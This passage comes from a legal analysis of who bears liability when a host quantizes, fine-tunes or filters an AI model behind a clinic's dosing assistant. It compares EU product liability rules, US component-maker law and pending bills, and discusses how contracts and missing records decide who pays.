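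Academic proposals mostly favour matching a company's duties to its control over the system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses four criteria: who controls the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. Under all four, the host is responsible for its own changes. It chose the 4-bit format, could have expected some loss of accuracy, saved money on chips and has the weights it needs for testing.

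The firm still has to test the assistant, because only it knows how nurses use the answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economics of accidents to explain why holding only one company responsible may not be enough. If several companies can each reduce a risk, any company that faces no liability has too little reason to spend money reducing it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

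On December 9, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law on defective products. It imposes liability without fault. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 law, which doesn't mention software. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a major update in 2027 could bring an older assistant under the new rules.

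Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, Croatia had done so by late November, while Austria and Bulgaria had only drafts. The delay matters to patients because they generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers reach through the cloud. The companies in the clinic's chain would have these roles:

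| Company | Probable role | Liability to an injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Manufacturer of the assistant | Yes, including for a defective component that it chose to connect |
| Host | Manufacturer of a component | Yes, if its altered model made the assistant defective |
| Aggregator | Distributor, or importer if the host is outside the EU | As a distributor, only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and it can't name one, or its own supplier, within a month; as an importer, yes |
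| Developer | Manufacturer of the original model, unless the open-source exclusion applies | Only if the original was defective |
| Clinic | User of the product | Not under this directive, but possibly for negligence under national law |

The firm is the most exposed to liability. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software or a connected service within its control. "Control" includes a service that someone else supplies with the manufacturer's consent. If the host secretly switches the model from 16 bits to 4 in February, the firm could argue that it consented to the service but not to the switch. A court would probably reject this, because the firm agreed to rely on a service that the host could update. The patient could therefore claim against the firm over a change the firm knew nothing about.

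Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Where safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

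Unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold, this test can cover a 4-bit conversion that makes a model's answers about dosing less reliable. A modifier can defend itself by proving that the damage came from a part it did not affect. That defence works better for a company that replaces a car's brakes than for one that fine-tunes a model, because fine-tuning can change the model's answers on any subject.

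### Open weights and the developer

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a quantized model is not liable under it. If a company builds that model into a product, anyone the product harms can claim from the company but not from the volunteer.

It is less clear whether the directive covers a business that gives away weights. A claimant could argue that the release is commercial because it advertises the developer's paid service, and the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. The developer could answer that uploading open-source software to a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially, and that a wider rule would punish companies for sharing. Courts will probably have to look at what else the developer sells and whether the free release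 promotes it.

Read literally, the rule could also make the developer answerable for the host's fine-tuning when the licence is open. The developer's "control" includes modifications it authorises, and the Apache licence on the clinic's model authorises everyone to modify it. It makes more sense to count a modification as authorised only if the developer agreed to that particular one. Otherwise, the developer would be treated as having more control over a stranger's modification that its licence allowed than over one it forbade.

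### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

A host might argue that it supplied bad information rather than a bad product. The Court of Justice accepted a similar distinction in *VI v KRONE* in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

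The European Union's explanatory notes to the new directive keep this distinction. Information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book. Under the same note, however, software is a product because running it can cause damage. The assistant calculated the dose rather than merely reproducing an article, so the patient has the stronger argument.

The patient must still show that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Every language model makes some mistakes, so one wrong answer may not be enough. But a company that sells an assistant for checking doses invites people to rely on the doses it gives. Warning users that "AI can make mistakes" does not protect the company from liability, because under the directive's notes a warning cannot cure a defective product. For the same reason, disclosing its 4-bit weights does not remove a host's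 liability to the patient, although it may affect how the host and the firm divide the compensation.

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. A clinic that paid for a premium model and got a cheaper one would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

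In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Parliament debated bringing it back in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wants AI makers to be liable like any other manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Kokalari has a point about the number of rules, but the AI Act does not provide compensation. The Product Liability Directive already covers the phone charger, so the main gap is in the losses that directive excludes.

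### Evidence and presumptions

A patient can't see the host's weights or filters. The directive deals with this in stages:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the answer on the nurse's screen and the medical record.
2. The court can then order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
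4. If the case is still too complex to prove, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

A court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This includes failing to keep legally required logs. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the others. A third party's mistake does not reduce the patient's claim against a manufacturer, so the manufacturer owes the full amount even if a nurse should have checked the dose.

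### Component makers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used statement of that law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into another product and the integration made that product defective.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the second rule on a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that Google had supplied technology and helped build the service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the component-maker claim against Google continue, along with a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The judge treated the app as a product where the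 claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction similar to the EU's between software and information.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. The ruling established only that the claims were plausible enough to go forward, but it is still useful guidance for intermediaries. A host that tuned its model for the firm's clinics may well have participated in building the assistant, while a developer that published open weights and never dealt with the host has not. If the host's altered model is itself defective, the patient doesn't need to show that the host participated.

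States also differ in how they divide liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado's new law on automated decisions will divide responsibility in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Some states make a defendant pay the full amount only if its share of the fault passes a threshold, such as 51%. Suppose an injured patient is owed $300,000 and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the host, 30% on the firm and 10% on the clinic. Under a 51% rule, the patient can collect the full amount from the host but only $90,000 from the firm. If the host is an anonymous reseller that has disappeared, the patient loses the host's $180,000 share. Under the EU's rule, the firm would have to pay the full $300,000.

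### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises, in some cases even if they were not at fault. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a deployer that substantially modified a system would count as its developer.

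The bill's definition of a substantial modification may be too narrow to cover the clinic's host. In the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a modification is substantial only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that releases weights under Apache 2.0 authorises nearly all modifications, and any developer would anticipate quantization. The host could therefore argue that its changes were not substantial, however much they altered the model's answers.

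This could leave the developer exposed to liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes substantial modification as the only exception to a developer's strict liability under the bill. The developer would still be liable only if it had supplied a defective product, and it could argue that a stranger's 4-bit copy was not its product. But it would be better for Congress to base liability on who made the change and whether it increased the danger, rather than on whether a licence allowed it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) supports this division, arguing that liability should move from the developer to those downstream when a modification removes a model's safeguards.

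National Law Review reports that the bill would also let some deployers leave a case if the developer was available and solvent. That would spare a clinic from defending a lawsuit over a model it had only used, but it would not help a patient whose real complaint was against the host.

PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Two newer proposals concentrate on developers. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan announced in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, according to *The strongest AI bills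 yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Either proposal could fail to address the clinic's problem if "developer" meant only the company that originally trained the model.

### Protection for companies that change nothing

The EU's Digital Services Act protects internet companies from liability for illegal content from their users. A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, has this protection only if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A service that temporarily stores copies to speed up delivery must not modify the information either. Both may still make technical adjustments that don't affect the information's integrity.

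This approach would be attractive for AI intermediaries. An aggregator would be protected only if it passed on every request and answer unchanged, without inserting a prompt or cutting the conversation. Companies would then have a financial reason to leave the service unaltered, or at least to keep proof that they had.

Existing law protects companies that carry other people's information. This protection does not extend to a company that hosts a model, because the host generates the answer. An aggregator that only forwards text has a better claim to protection, although choosing the host goes beyond passive transmission. The protection also concerns illegal content, and an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is usually lawful, though dangerous. The Product Liability Directive preserves the protection for online platforms that act only as intermediaries in a sale, but removes it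 if they act as manufacturers or importers.

A rule that protected hosts from liability only if they made no changes to a model might also lead them to turn off safety filters that prevent more injuries than they cause. The Digital Services Act avoids a similar problem by letting companies look for illegal content voluntarily without losing protection for that reason alone. An equivalent rule for AI could protect hosts that use safety filters they have tested and disclosed, but not hosts that use secret ones.

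### What the contracts change

Most licences and terms of service are written to move the risk to the customer. Apache 2.0 offers the model "as is" and disclaims liability as far as the law allows. A host may promise its own customers more, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the original contributors from any claims that result. The Llama 3.1 licence goes further by requiring licensees to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims about their use of the model.

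The aggregator OpenRouter also limits its responsibility. Its terms offer the service "as is" and bind customers to the model suppliers' terms. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan similarly leaves its client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

Some cloud companies and developers promise to indemnify customers, which means they will pay if someone sues the customer. These promises usually cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, so they wouldn't pay for an injured patient. They can also stop applying when somebody changes the service. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, which Williams and colleagues cite, exclude claims that arise from modifications by others. Microsoft's copyright commitment for Azure OpenAI requires customers to keep certain safeguards in place. A firm that bought such a model through an intermediary could lose cover because of a change it didn't know about.

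None of these terms binds the patient, who did not agree to them. The Product Liability Directive also bars companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability between developers and deployers unenforceable as well.

Contracts between companies still affect how they share the loss after the patient has been paid. Suppose the firm pays €300,000 and its contract limits the aggregator's liability to a year's fees of €6,000. The firm might recover only 2% of its loss from the aggregator, even if the aggregator was at fault. The directive lets the firm claim against the host without a contract between them, subject to national law. As an exception, small software makers can get a larger manufacturer to waive this right in advance.

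Before it buys, the firm should therefore negotiate a contract that requires the aggregator to pay for injuries caused by undisclosed changes, pass the same duty on to its hosts, and keep records long enough for a claim. Schnurr sensibly proposes that the more a component affects the risk, the more information its supplier should have to give a customer who asks for it under the AI Act. In a dosing assistant, the model affects almost all of the risk.

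### One wrong dose with three possible causes

Suppose the firm launches a new version of the assistant in the EU in January 2027, after the host releases a new version of its service with the same four changes. In March a nurse asks about a painkiller for a patient with severe kidney disease. The correct answer is: "The usual dose is one tablet. In severe kidney disease, give 5 mg of the liquid instead." The nurse gives a tablet, the patient is injured, and the damage comes to €300,000.

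The host's changes could have caused this in three ways:

- **Quantization:** the 4-bit copy wrongly says that one tablet is suitable in severe kidney disease.
- **The filter:** the model answers correctly, but a rule that removes opioid doses in milligrams deletes the second sentence and leaves the first.
- **Fine-tuning:** the host's medical training text included an outdated leaflet that recommended one tablet for everyone.

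An auditor can separate these causes by asking the same question 100 times at each stage, with the host's prompt and settings. The invented results below show how many answers would be dangerously wrong in each case:

| Version tested | If quantization is the cause | If the filter is the cause | If fine-tuning is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned 16-bit weights | 3 | 2 | 71 |
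| Fine-tuned 4-bit weights, before the filter | 64 | 3 | 70 |
| Complete service | 64 | 96 | 70 |

The number rises sharply at the step that caused the problem. In all three cases the developer can show that its own model usually answered correctly, so the patient has little chance of recovering damages from the developer. The patient can claim the full €300,000 from either the firm or the host, and the clinic may also be liable for negligence if a careful nurse would have checked.

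The main dispute is between the firm and the host. If quantization caused the error, the host should normally bear most of the cost, because it made the change and could have tested it. That would be less clear if the host had sent the firm test results showing more dosing errors and the firm had launched the assistant anyway.

If the host reported that its filter had acted and the firm's software ignored the report, the nurse never saw a warning that could have prevented the injury. The firm might then have to bear a large share of the responsibility, even though the host's rule deleted the dose. If the host sent no report, its own position is much worse.

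A host that fine-tuned the model might blame whoever wrote the leaflet. That defence is unlikely to work under product liability law, since the leaflet is information and the host chose to train on it. It could also point to a clause forbidding medical use, but such a clause is hard to take seriously when the host trained the model on medical questions.

General test scores can't replace this investigation. In the host's earlier test, wrong answers rose from 27 to 36 out of 300. If the changes caused all nine extra errors and corrected none, they would account for only a quarter of the 36. Someone relying on these scores alone could not show that the changes probably caused a particular error. The patient may not need to show this, since it is enough that the assistant was defective, but the firm does if it wants the host to reimburse it.

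A patient would find the same case harder to win in most American states. The patient could demand the host's records during a lawsuit, but usually couldn't rely on a presumption like the EU's if the technical evidence remained unclear.

### How missing records decide who pays

The host doesn't need a record that separates its quantization from its fine-tuning to settle the bill, because it is responsible for both. The important records separate one company's work from another's:

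| Missing record | What nobody can establish | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Which host answered | Whose model gave the dose | The firm, which may have no one to claim from; possibly the aggregator, if it can't name a supplier |
| The answer as it left the host | Whether the host, the aggregator or the firm deleted a sentence | The firm, because the patient saw the fault in its product |
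| The version in use that day | Whether a later test used the same model | Whichever company has to prove its case |
| Notices and test results | Whether the firm knew about the change | The host, if it relies on having warned the firm |

The directive gives companies a reason to keep records, but a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence that it has. If a host refuses to hand over a log, its product is presumed defective, but this presumption does not apply on that ground if the host never kept a log. The patient can still rely on the log's absence if the law required the host to keep one. The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but if the assistant is a medical device, that duty does not begin until August 2028.

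Keeping nothing is still a poor strategy for the host, because it has to prove most of its own defences, including that its changes did not affect the part that failed. Without the earlier weights, it can't run the comparison that might clear it. If the case is too complex for the patient to prove, the court can also presume a defect, and the host will have no evidence to rebut it.

The directive's presumptions help injured people claim compensation, but they may not help the firm recover what it has paid. National law may require the firm to prove that the host was at fault. The firm could pass on most of the €300,000 bill if it saved the raw response, the host's name and the version number, but could be left with the whole bill if it saved only the text on the nurse's screen.

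Companies need to keep these records much longer than many do now. Teichmann notes that deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no more than ten years after the product went on the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

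The host could store ten years of model files cheaply. At about 176 gigabytes a version and one version a month, they would total about 21 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Keeping patients' questions for that long is a greater risk to privacy. The clinic could keep the text with the medical record, while the host kept only a hash of that text, the version number and the filter's actions. Together they could reconstruct the event without the host having to keep patients' questions for ten years.

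Records will sometimes be missing, no matter what the rules require. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests industry-funded compensation for such cases, and points to the American vaccine injury fund. That fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund would pay patients without years of argument over weights and filters. But careful hosts would subsidise careless ones unless the fund charged companies more when they could not produce their records.
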